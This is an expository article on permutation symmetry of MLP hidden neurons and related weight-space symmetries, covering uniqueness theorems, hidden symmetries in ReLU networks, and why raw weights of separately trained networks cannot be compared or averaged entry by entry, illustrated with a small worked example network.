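# Permutation symmetry of MLP neurons and the analysis of neural network weights

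## Hidden neurons and why their order does not matter

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the function gives good outputs on example data. Whatever the network has learned is therefore in its weights, and some researchers try to find out what that is by studying the weights directly, without running the network on inputs.

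Permutation symmetry is an obstacle to analyzing neural network weights. The feedforward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), is one of the most common parts of a neural network, and its hidden neurons have no natural order. Reordering them along with their weights leaves the function exactly the same, but the weight matrices look quite different. Robert Hecht-Nielsen stated this early on, in a 1990 book chapter called *On the Algebraic Structure of Feedforward Network Weight Spaces*. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, call that chapter the seminal work on the subject.

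### What a hidden neuron is

An MLP takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function s to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are called hidden neurons because they are neither the input nor the output. A common choice for s is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

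Hidden neuron number i has a list of incoming weights wᵢ (one for each input number), a single added number bᵢ called its bias, and an outgoing weight aᵢ. Its value is s(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The outgoing weight then scales this value. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the whole layer as a sum with one term per neuron:

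f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ s(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

If the layer has several outputs, aᵢ is a list with one entry for each. All the weights of one hidden neuron, incoming and outgoing, written as a single list, make up its neuron vector. (Many authors also use "MLP" for a longer chain with several hidden layers, each of which feeds the next.)

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, in which MLPs alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer in terms of its residual stream, a running vector that every attention layer and every MLP reads from and adds to. For an MLP in a transformer, x is the current content of the residual stream (up to a normalisation step), and neuron i adds the vector aᵢ, scaled by the neuron's value, back to the stream. Elhage and colleagues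 note that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 3,072 neurons in each MLP and 768 dimensions in its stream. The other layers receive only the sum of the 3,072 scaled vectors, not the individual neurons' values, so the order of the neurons does not affect them.

### Reordering the terms of a sum

Permutation symmetry for one layer follows from the formula, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If neurons 1 and 2 trade places, each keeping its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, the same terms appear in a different order and f(x) is the same for every x.

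A small network makes this concrete. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

which has three hidden neurons, no biases, incoming rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and outgoing weights 1, 1 and −1. This example network will return throughout. Now move the first neuron to the end. The rows become (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and the outgoing weights become 1, −1, 1. At the input (1, −1) the two versions compute:

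| Position | Original: incoming | Outgoing | Term | Reordered: incoming | Outgoing | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 1 | | | 1 |

Both give 1. The outgoing weights have to move with the rows. If only the rows are reordered and the outgoing weights stay at 1, 1, −1, the output at (1, −1) becomes −1, so the network computes a different function. The symmetry covers only six of the 362,880 ways to rearrange the example network's nine weights, namely those that reorder the neurons and keep each neuron's weights together.

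In matrix form, let W₁ be the matrix whose rows are the incoming weights and W₂ the matrix whose columns are the outgoing weights, so that (leaving out biases) f(x) = W₂ s(W₁x). A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere; multiplying by it on the left reorders rows. The reordering replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ is the transpose of P and undoes what P does. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, give the proof in one line:

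W₂Pᵀ s(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP s(W₁x) = W₂ s(W₁x)

The first step holds because s acts on each number separately and in the same way, so reordering before or after s gives the same result. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The argument also works with biases if the hidden biases b₁ become Pb₁ and any output bias stays the same. The first step would fail if each neuron had its own nonlinear function and those functions stayed in place while the weights moved.

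The proof holds for any values of W₁ and W₂. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) distinguishes universal symmetries, which hold for every input and every setting of the weights, from accidental ones, which hold only at particular settings. Permutation symmetry is universal, so a network has it before, during and after training.

### Several hidden layers

When one hidden layer feeds directly into another, each can have its own reordering. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, write the general rule for a network with L hidden layers as

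Wₖ′ = Pₖ Wₖ Pₖ₋₁ᵀ and bₖ′ = Pₖ bₖ, for k = 1, …, L + 1

where Wₖ and bₖ are the weight matrix and biases of layer k, and Pₖ is the reordering of its neurons. The first and last permutations, P₀ and P_L₊₁, are identity matrices, because the inputs and outputs have fixed meanings: the first input of the example network is x₁ and has to stay x₁.

Reordering hidden neurons can permute both the rows and the columns of a weight matrix between two hidden layers. Pₖ permutes the rows, which correspond to neurons in the matrix's own layer, and Pₖ₋₁ permutes the columns, which correspond to neurons in the previous layer. Both the row index and the column index of an entry are therefore arbitrary. MLPs in a transformer are simpler in this respect because the residual stream lies between any two of them, and every layer shares its coordinates. Reordering the hidden neurons of one MLP affects only the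 rows of its first matrix, the corresponding biases, and the columns of its second matrix.

### How many orderings there are

A layer of n hidden neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orderings, because any of the n neurons can go first, any of the remaining n − 1 can go second, and so on. The example network has 3! = 6. Reed and Marks (1999) give the same formula in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on feedforward networks. They calculate that a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings when they include the sign changes that some nonlinear functions also allow.

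The numbers of possible orderings for separate layers multiply, because the order chosen in one layer doesn't restrict the order in the next. Piven and colleagues trained, among other networks, classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and 26,506 weights and biases in all, which is tiny by present standards. Each layer has 32! orderings, about 2.6 × 10³⁵, and the two layers together have about 7 × 10⁷⁰.

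The 3,072 hidden neurons of a single GPT-2 small MLP can be ordered in 3,072! ways. Stirling's approximation, ln n! ≈ n ln n − n + ½ ln(2πn), gives ln 3,072! ≈ 24,668.4 − 3,072 + 4.9 ≈ 21,601.4. Dividing by ln 10 gives 9,381.3, so one MLP has about 10^9,381 orderings. The model's twelve MLPs together have about 10^112,576. Attention heads can also be reordered, but each layer has far fewer of them. Checking the orderings one at a time is infeasible for any network of practical size.

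These figures count different weight settings only if no two neurons in a layer have the same neuron vector, because swapping two identical neurons leaves the weights unchanged. Neurons whose weights start from random real numbers are practically never identical.

### Orbit, quotient, invariant, equivariant

The reorderings of n neurons form a group: applying one after another gives another reordering, every reordering has an inverse that undoes it, and leaving everything in place counts as a reordering. The orbit of a weight setting under a group of symmetries is the set of all settings that the group's members can turn it into. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses this definition. The example network's orbit under neuron reordering has six members. Theiss and colleagues also allow other kinds of change, which makes orbits larger, so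 an orbit has to be defined relative to a specific group.

Quotienting out the symmetry means treating all the members of an orbit as one object. For a single hidden layer, that object is the unordered collection of neuron vectors. In the example network, if we write each neuron's incoming weights followed by its outgoing weight, the collection contains (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Two consecutive hidden layers are harder to describe, because each second-layer neuron's incoming weights are listed in the arbitrary order of the first-layer neurons.

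One can also try to choose a single representative from each orbit, as Hecht-Nielsen did. According to Zhao and colleagues, he constructed a cone in the space of weights that contains a reordered copy of every point and, for a network with h hidden neurons, fills only 1/h of the space. Requiring the first neuron to have the largest bias, for example, defines a cone with these properties. He also proved that there is a minimal search set, in which no two points are reorderings of each other. He, An Mei Chen and Haw-minn Lu later derived simple equations for such sets in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (1993).

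The other two terms, invariant and equivariant, describe calculations that take the weights as input. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a calculation g as invariant if g(σU) = g(U) for every weight setting U and every reordering σ, and as equivariant if g(σU) = σg(U), so that reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. In the example network, the sum of the outgoing weights is invariant because it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in all six versions. The list of the neuron vectors' squared lengths is equivariant, and changes from (2, 2, 3) to (2, 3, 2) when the first neuron moves to the end. The first entry of W₁ is neither, since it changes from 1 to 0 with the same move. Zhou and colleagues point out that an invariant step after an equivariant one gives an invariant result. For example, adding up the squared lengths gives 7 in any order.

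### Why training does not pick an order

Standard training does not sort neurons into a consistent order, so the fifth neuron of one network need not correspond to the fifth neuron of another. There are two reasons for this.

The usual procedures draw the random starting weights of every neuron in a layer independently from the same distribution, so every order of a given set of starting neurons is equally likely. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) calls the index of a neuron "an arbitrary labeling".

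The second reason is that the training steps are equivariant. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the example data. Gradient descent computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Since reordering the neurons does not change the function, it does not change the loss either, and the gradient at the reordered weights is the reordered gradient. Piven and colleagues illustrate this with the toy loss w₁² + w₂², where swapping the weights from (1, 2) to (2, 1) swaps the gradient from (2, 4) to (4, 2).

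Suppose the example network receives the input (2, −1), for which it gives 1, and the correct answer is 0. The loss is half the squared error, and a training step subtracts 0.1 times the loss's slope with respect to each weight from that weight. The neuron vector (1, 0, 1) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.8), and (1, 1, −1) becomes (1.2, 0.9, −1.1). The vector (0, 1, 1) does not change because that neuron's value is zero on this input. Each change depends only on the neuron's own weights, the input, and the error at the output, not on the neuron's position. Starting from the reordered network therefore gives the same three new vectors in the reordered positions, and repeating the step preserves this correspondence.

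Piven and colleagues combine the two facts to prove that if the starting distribution is invariant and training is equivariant, the distribution of trained networks is invariant too. Training was therefore exactly as likely to produce a given trained network with its neurons in any other order. The result also covers stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of data at each step, and Adam, a widely used variant that adapts the step size for each weight. For Adam, the running averages must start at zero and the settings must be the same for all neurons in a layer. The result can fail if the training procedure refers to neurons by number. For example, if a fixed mask switches off the same neurons throughout training, the result holds only for reorderings that leave the mask unchanged.

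Laurent and colleagues trained networks with two hidden neurons on a simple classification problem and plotted the output weights of 10,000 of them. The main cluster of points appears twice, once for each order of the two neurons. Networks with many more neurons have far more of these copies than any collection could sample. Piven and colleagues trained 10,000 of the digit classifiers described above. Each has about 7 × 10⁷⁰ orderings, so it is practically impossible for two of them to have the same neuron order by chance.

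Sorting a network's neurons before training does not guarantee that they will be sorted afterward. Reed and Marks write that pure gradient descent stays inside the cone where it started, which would keep sorted neurons in order, but this older claim seems too strong. Suppose the neurons are sorted by bias. When two neurons have equal biases, their other weights will usually still differ, so their biases receive different gradients and one can overtake the other. Only two neurons with identical neuron vectors are bound to move together.

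Networks that share a starting point inherit the same neuron order, so neuron 5 in one usually corresponds to neuron 5 in another. This applies to checkpoints from a single training run and to models trained further from a common base. Piven and colleagues describe earlier projects that built their collections of networks this way to avoid the ordering problem. The method does not work for networks that other people have already trained separately, because the neuron order in each depends on its own random initialization.

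## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged

Reordering a layer's neurons leaves the network's output unchanged for any nonlinear function s that the neurons share, but some choices of s also allow other changes that have no effect. These matter because a method can quotient out only the symmetries its designers know about. If two networks still have different weights after their neurons are put in the same order, they may compute different functions, or they may differ only by one of these other changes.

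### Sign flips and rescaling

Tanh, an S-shaped function that was common in older networks, is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias therefore reverses the sign of its value, and reversing the sign of its outgoing weight cancels this change. Each of the n neurons in a layer can be flipped in this way, which together with the n! orderings of the neurons gives 2ⁿ n! equivalent settings. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), equals ½ plus an odd function, so the same flip only shifts the output by a constant, which the output bias can absorb.

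Sign flips affect even simple comparisons of weights. In *Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Niroomand and Wales (2023) trained small networks many times on the same task and looked for weights that barely varied within a group of solutions. A weight of 2 in one solution and −2 in another can belong to the same neuron before and after a sign flip, so Niroomand and Wales kept only one solution from each set of equivalent ones.

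ReLU is not odd, but ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for every positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c therefore leaves the function unchanged. In the example network, c = 2 turns the neuron vector (1, 0, 1) into (2, 0, ½). Since c can be any positive number, the equivalent settings form continuous families. Rescaling expands the six points of the example network's orbit under reordering into six three-dimensional surfaces, with one free factor for each neuron. An observable that is invariant under reordering can still depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, the sum of the neuron vectors' squared lengths is 7 in every order, but the rescaling above raises it to 9.25.

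Rescaling is much easier to remove than reordering because it requires no search over possibilities. One can divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their combined length and multiply the outgoing weight by the same number. Weight decay, a common training method that pulls all weights toward zero, also pushes each neuron toward a particular scale, because the sum of squares is smallest when the incoming and outgoing parts of a neuron vector have equal lengths. For the neuron (1, 1, −1), this happens at c ≈ 0.84, where both lengths are about 1.19.

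Zhao and colleagues extend the rule to nonlinear functions with s(cz) = c^α s(z), where scaling the incoming weights by c requires dividing the outgoing weight by c^α. For squared ReLU, α is 2. Without a nonlinear function, the layer computes W₂W₁x, and we can replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ for any invertible matrix G, because W₂G⁻¹GW₁ = W₂W₁. Attention heads have this larger freedom too. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately rules out most choices of G.

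A single neuron with GELU or SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, allows neither a sign flip nor a rescaling. GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU(z) is z times the logistic sigmoid of z. Neither function is odd, and scaling the input does not scale the output by the same factor. GPT-2 uses GELU, but its MLPs still have a rescaling at their input, because the normalisation step before each MLP multiplies every entry of the stream by a learned number. Doubling one of these numbers and its learned shift while halving the matching column of W₁ leaves the function unchanged. Multiplying the learned numbers into W₁ removes this freedom.

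### Gated MLPs

Many recent language models, including Meta's Llama models, use gated MLPs. In the SwiGLU version, each hidden neuron has two lists of incoming weights, and the layer computes

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ SiLU(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x)

where gᵢ holds the gate weights, uᵢ the ungated weights and aᵢ the outgoing weights. Reordering the neurons has to move all three lists together, so the neuron vector consists of gᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ.

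The table of common components in the survey by Zhao and colleagues has no entry for gated MLPs, but their rescaling symmetry follows from the formula. No nonlinear function is applied to the ungated part, so multiplying uᵢ by any nonzero number c and dividing aᵢ by c leaves the function unchanged. Unlike the ReLU factor, c can be negative. The sign of a single entry of uᵢ or aᵢ therefore has no meaning by itself, and a negative outgoing weight does not show that the neuron lowers an output. The products of the entries of aᵢ with the entries of uᵢ are invariant. The gate weights cannot be rescaled in this way, because multiplying the input of SiLU by a constant does not generally multiply its output by the same constant.

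### Duplicate and dead neurons

Sign flips and rescalings leave the function unchanged at every weight setting. Some other changes do so only at special settings, usually because the network has a redundant neuron.

We can add a fourth neuron, (5, 7, 0), to the example network without changing the function. Its outgoing weight is zero, so its incoming weights could be anything. We can also replace (1, 0, 1) with two neurons that have the same incoming weights, as long as their outgoing weights sum to 1. For example, the two could be (1, 0, 0.3) and (1, 0, 0.7), or (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −4). A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero adds a constant, which an output bias could supply instead.

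ReLU networks can also have dead neurons, which output zero on every input they can receive. The inputs to a second hidden layer are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. A neuron in that layer with only negative incoming weights and a negative bias therefore always outputs zero, and small changes to those weights don't change the network's function.

Uniqueness theorems usually exclude such cases by requiring the weights to be "irreducible" or "generic". Theiss and colleagues call a weight setting irreducible if no setting in its orbit has fewer neurons, where the orbit includes settings reached by merging duplicate neurons or dropping neurons that contribute nothing. A generic setting avoids a stated list of exact coincidences, such as duplicate neurons and zero outgoing weights. It can still contain dead neurons in later ReLU layers, because these usually stay dead when their weights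 change slightly. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) therefore treats neurons that contribute nothing to the output as a separate case.

### When the function determines the weights

Zhao and colleagues call a group of symmetries complete if it connects any two weight settings that give the same function. Héctor Sussmann proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden tanh layer in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992). His theorem requires that no outgoing weight is zero, that no neuron is constant, and that no two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exact negatives of each other. Two networks that meet these conditions and compute the same function differ only by reordering of neurons and sign flips.

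The proof uses the linear independence of tanh neurons that meet these conditions. This means that a weighted sum of them, plus a constant, is zero for every input only if all the coefficients are zero. If two such networks compute the same function, their difference is a sum of tanh terms that is zero everywhere. Each term from the first network must therefore cancel with a term from the second that has the same incoming weights and bias, up to sign. No two neurons within one network match in this way, so the cancellation pairs the neurons of the two networks one to one, and the outgoing weights in each pair must agree up to the same sign.

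Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) studied transformations of the whole weight space of tanh networks. Their group consists of neuron exchanges and sign flips. The research notes *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) describe their theory of these discrete symmetries as fairly complete, but add that the three leave little room for continuous symmetries and say little about them. Neither exchanges nor flips change the sum of the squared weights, so all the copies of a network that they produce lie at the same distance from the origin.

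In *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output* (1994), Charles Fefferman extended uniqueness to tanh networks with any number of hidden layers, under stricter conditions. Weights and biases must not be zero, biases within a layer must have different absolute values, and the ratios of certain weights must avoid a list of simple fractions. Almost every weight setting satisfies these conditions. When they hold, the function determines the number of layers, their widths, and the weights, up to reordering and sign flips.

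Zhao and colleagues list similar theorems for other functions, but these don't cover GELU or SiLU. Albertini and Sontag (1993) require s(0) = 0, a nonzero slope at zero and a second derivative of zero there, but the second derivative at zero is about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU. Kůrková and Kainen (1994) require s to level off for large inputs, whereas GELU and SiLU keep growing.

For deep ReLU networks, the uniqueness results are weaker. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) considers networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) state its result in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*: if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an open set of weight settings that the function determines, among generic settings, up to reordering and positive rescaling. An open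 set contains all settings close enough to any of its members, but it can still be a small part of the weight space. The theorem therefore shows that such settings exist, but not that a given trained network is one of them.

### A second form of the example network

The linear independence behind Sussmann's theorem fails for ReLU. For every z,

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

because one of the two terms is always zero. We can therefore replace each ReLU(z) in the example network with z + ReLU(−z). The added linear terms are x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = 0, which leaves

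f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

At the input (2, −1), the original form gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and the new form gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The new neuron vectors are (−1, 0, 1), (0, −1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Reordering and positive rescaling cannot make a positive weight negative, so they cannot turn one form into the other. Both forms have the same squared weights, so weight decay penalises them equally. The function has creases along three different lines and each ReLU neuron creates only one, so no smaller network can compute it and neither form has a spare neuron to remove.

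GELU and SiLU satisfy the same identity. For GELU, GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z because the probabilities that a standard normal variable is below z and below −z sum to 1. The identity also holds exactly for the tanh-based approximation of GELU that GPT-2 uses. With GELU in place of ReLU, both forms of the example network give about 0.954 at (2, −1).

Gated MLPs have a similar exception. With two inputs p and q, the two-neuron SwiGLU layer q SiLU(p) − p SiLU(q) computes the same function as q SiLU(−p) − p SiLU(−q), because the two forms differ by qp − pq, which is zero. The allowed rescalings cannot turn one form into the other, since they do not change the gate weights, and here the gate weights change sign.

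A ReLU neuron with input z outputs ½|z| + ½z. Flipping the neuron, which means reversing the signs of its incoming weights and bias, keeps ½|z| and reverses the sign of ½z. A group of neurons can therefore be flipped together without changing the function exactly when their ½z terms, each multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight, add up to zero or to a constant that an output bias can absorb. In the example network, only the group of all three neurons satisfies this condition. If the first outgoing weight were 1.01 instead of 1, flipping all three would change the output by 0.01 x₁.

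For one hidden ReLU layer, this reasoning gives a complete test. Theiss and colleagues group the neurons that share a crease and add up each group's outgoing weights, each multiplied by the length of the neuron's incoming weights and bias, then add up the linear parts. Two settings are equivalent under their list of symmetries exactly when all these totals agree. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that closely related quantities fully determine the function: the creases, the change of slope across each one, and the formula on one region.

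Papers state the conditions of the one-layer theorem differently. Zhao and colleagues summarise a 2020 result by Petzka and colleagues as ruling out further symmetries unless two neurons share a crease. Separate creases are not enough, because the example network has three of them and still has a second form. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe the same result as applying to generic weights, with exceptions where a group of neurons combines into a linear function. Grillo and Montúfar's definition of generic excludes the example network because W₂W₁ is (0, 0), which has rank 0 where rank 1 is possible.

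Such a coincidence is less likely when the MLP has more outputs. In GPT-2 small, aᵢ and wᵢ each have 768 entries, so the linear parts of a flipped group would have to satisfy 768 × 768 = 589,824 equations at once. An exact flip in an ordinary trained MLP of this kind would be surprising.

### Hidden symmetries in deeper ReLU networks

In deeper ReLU networks, extra symmetries do not need an exact coincidence. Consider a second hidden layer that receives two nonnegative numbers h₁ and h₂ and computes

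ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂)

The second neuron is always on, so it behaves like a linear function. If the first neuron flips, the second can compensate, which gives ReLU(h₂ − h₁) + ReLU(2h₁ + h₂). At h = (3, 1), both forms give 7. The adjustment also works after a small change to any of the weights. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show more generally that a layer with nonnegative inputs can flip its nonlinear neurons if its linear neurons can compensate. This is less likely to apply to transformer MLPs, because they read from the residual stream, whose entries can be negative.

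Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetry" for any function-preserving change beyond reordering and positive rescaling. They describe four ways in which one can arise:

- A neuron may be dead.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be active on the same input, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later layer may erase distinctions that earlier layers made, along with the effect of the weights that made them.
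- The values reaching a layer may all lie in a flat subspace, so a neuron's incoming weights can change in directions outside it.

They also prove that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, some region of positive volume in weight space has no hidden symmetries. To estimate how often random networks have no hidden symmetries, they measure functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. Each hidden ReLU neuron can be rescaled in one way without changing the function, so the maximum functional dimension is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with five inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons each and one output has 95 weights and biases in their setup, so its maximum is 80.

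They drew 5,000 random starting points for each architecture and computed the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at many random inputs. The number of linearly independent gradients is an estimate of the functional dimension. The table shows the share of networks that reached the maximum functional dimension when the input and all hidden layers had the same width.

| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
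|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries were far more common in deeper networks. They were rarer in wider networks when the input grew too, but slightly more common when the input stayed fixed at five numbers and only the hidden layers widened. These networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages do not apply to large trained models. The method can also miss some independent directions, which would make the true share of networks that reach the maximum higher. It detects only continuous changes, so a network can reach the maximum and still have a separate second form, like the flipped layer above.

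In May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar proved that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of weight settings with no hidden symmetries, even when the comparison includes non-generic settings. "Most" in their title refers to architectures, not weight settings. They also constructed an open set of settings that have continuous hidden symmetries even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function, so pruning every spare neuron does not guarantee that the weights are unique.

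Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe every equivalent setting for generic weights in a class of networks with two hidden layers, which they call bottleneck architectures. For these networks, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two weight settings give the same function. They also show that checking a deep network layer by layer can miss symmetries, by constructing deep networks in which every pair of consecutive layers has unique weights, up to reordering and rescaling, but the whole network does not.

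### Is removing permutations enough?

Any comparison of the weights of separately trained MLPs has to account for neuron order. Which other changes to the weights leave the function unchanged depends on the network. With one hidden layer, the only others are sign flips for an irreducible tanh network and positive rescaling for a generic ReLU network. The same holds for deep tanh networks that meet Fefferman's conditions and for deep ReLU networks whose weights have no hidden symmetries, though generic weights can have them.

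None of these theorems covers deep networks with GELU or SwiGLU layers. Theiss and colleagues include functions such as GELU in their list of one-layer symmetries but do not claim that the list is complete. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) warns more generally that the known symmetries may be incomplete, except where one network learns to copy another. It is a reasonable working assumption that reordering is the only symmetry of a GELU layer, but nobody has proved this for the deep networks in use.

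Two networks compute the same function if reordering neurons and applying the other known symmetries can make their weights identical. If the weights still differ, the networks may still compute the same function, and determining whether they do requires a uniqueness theorem that covers both networks or a direct comparison of their outputs.

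## Why raw weights of two networks cannot be compared entry by entry

When two MLPs of the same shape are trained separately, comparing their weights position by position compares unrelated neurons. The example network and its reordered copy compute the same function, so a good comparison would find no difference between them, but this one does.

The table below pairs their neuron vectors by position and gives each pair's inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and average.

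| Position | Original | Reordered copy | Inner product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | (½, ½, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | 0 | (½, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | (1, ½, 0) |

### Distance and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for identical lists and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here the inner products add up to 1 and each network has squared length 7, so the two networks have a cosine similarity of 1/7, or about 0.14, even though they compute the same function. The straight-line distance between them is √(7 + 7 − 2) = √12 ≈ 3.46. A network with all-zero weights, which outputs 0 for every input, is closer to the original, at a distance of √7 ≈ 2.65.

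Networks with similar weights can also compute different functions. If we set the third neuron's outgoing weight to 0, the network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which gives 2 at the input (1, 1) where the original gives 0. The cosine similarity between the new weights and the original ones is still 0.93. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, call this kind of comparison "matrix similarity". They warn that permutation and rescaling severely limit its value as evidence that two networks compute the same function.

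### Averaging

Two of the three averaged neurons have an outgoing weight of 0, because in each of those positions one network has a neuron that adds to the output and the other has a neuron that subtracts from it. The averaged network therefore computes ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2). It outputs 0 at (1, −1), where both original networks output 1, and it outputs 1 at (1, 1), where both output 0.

The original networks output 0 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the smaller of the two absolute values when the signs differ. The output of the network with averaged weights depends only on x₁ + x₂, so it cannot distinguish these two cases. Averaging the two networks' outputs instead would preserve the function, because the outputs are equal. For trained networks, researchers measure the harm from averaging weights as a loss barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight line between two weight settings.

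### Single weights

The weight from input 1 to neuron 2 is 0 in the original and 1 in the reordered copy. Across all six orderings of the example network, it is 1 in four and 0 in two. The same counts hold for the weights from input 1 to neurons 1 and 3, so a neuron's number carries no information. A statement such as "the weight from input 1 to neuron 2 is large" can be true of one file of weights, but it doesn't describe anything that persists across training runs.

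Some statements about individual weights remain true when the neurons are reordered, as long as they identify the neuron by its other weights. For example, all six orderings contain a neuron that adds the two inputs and subtracts the result from the output.

### How the problem grows with width

The cosine of 1/7 belongs to one particular reordering. To find the typical value for a layer with neuron vectors v₁, …, vₙ, suppose we choose the reordering at random, with every order equally likely, and let σ(i) be the neuron that lands in position i. Each of the n neurons lands there with probability 1/n, so the expected vector at every position is the mean of all the neuron vectors. The expected inner product of the layer with its reordered copy is therefore

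E[Σᵢ vᵢ · v_σ(i)] = Σᵢ vᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ = (1/n) ‖Σᵢ vᵢ‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In the example network the neuron vectors sum to (2, 2, 1), which has squared length 9, so the formula gives 3. The inner products for the six orderings are 7, 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which do average 3. The average cosine similarity is 3/7.

Expanding ‖Σᵢ vᵢ‖² gives the sum of the neurons' squared lengths plus the inner products between different neurons. If the neuron vectors are roughly independent and average to zero, these inner products mostly cancel. The expected inner product between the layer and a randomly reordered copy is then about 1/n of the layer's total squared length, so their cosine similarity is about 1/n. Counting the neurons that keep their position gives the same result, because a random reordering leaves one of the n neurons in place on average, and only a neuron left in place is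 compared with itself.

An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons, so 1/n is about 0.0003, practically the same as the value for two unrelated layers with random weights. The distance between the layer and its copy is about √2 times the layer's length, so the copy is again farther from the layer than a layer of zeros would be.

Real layers satisfy the assumptions only approximately. *Find the Lady* (2023) gives some support for the independence assumption. It plots the similarity between the incoming weights of every pair of neurons in one layer, and each neuron was similar to hardly any other. The zero-mean assumption matters more, because the formula makes the average cosine equal to the squared length of the mean neuron vector divided by the neurons' mean squared length. A ratio of 0.1 gives an average cosine of 0.1 at any layer width. The cosine between two unrelated networks whose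 neurons have the same mean would be about the same, so a modest positive cosine may reflect only the mean neuron vector.

The usual remedy is to put the neurons in a common order before comparing the networks. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to align the neurons of classifiers trained from different random starts before comparing the classifiers.

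### Averages over many networks

Collecting more networks does not solve the problem. Training is equally likely to produce any order of the neurons, so over many separate runs, the average weight from a given input approaches the same value for every neuron in the layer. Measures of spread also fail, because reordering the neurons is enough to make a weight vary. Across the six orderings of the example network, the weight from input 1 to neuron 2 has a standard deviation of 0.47, although all six compute the same function.

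Niroomand and Wales counted a weight as conserved if its standard deviation across a group of solutions was below 0.01. In a small network for detecting credit card fraud, they found three such weights in the group containing the best solution, all connected to the same input. Shuffling these three weights lowered the best score from about 0.95 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling three random weights lowered it only to about 0.9.

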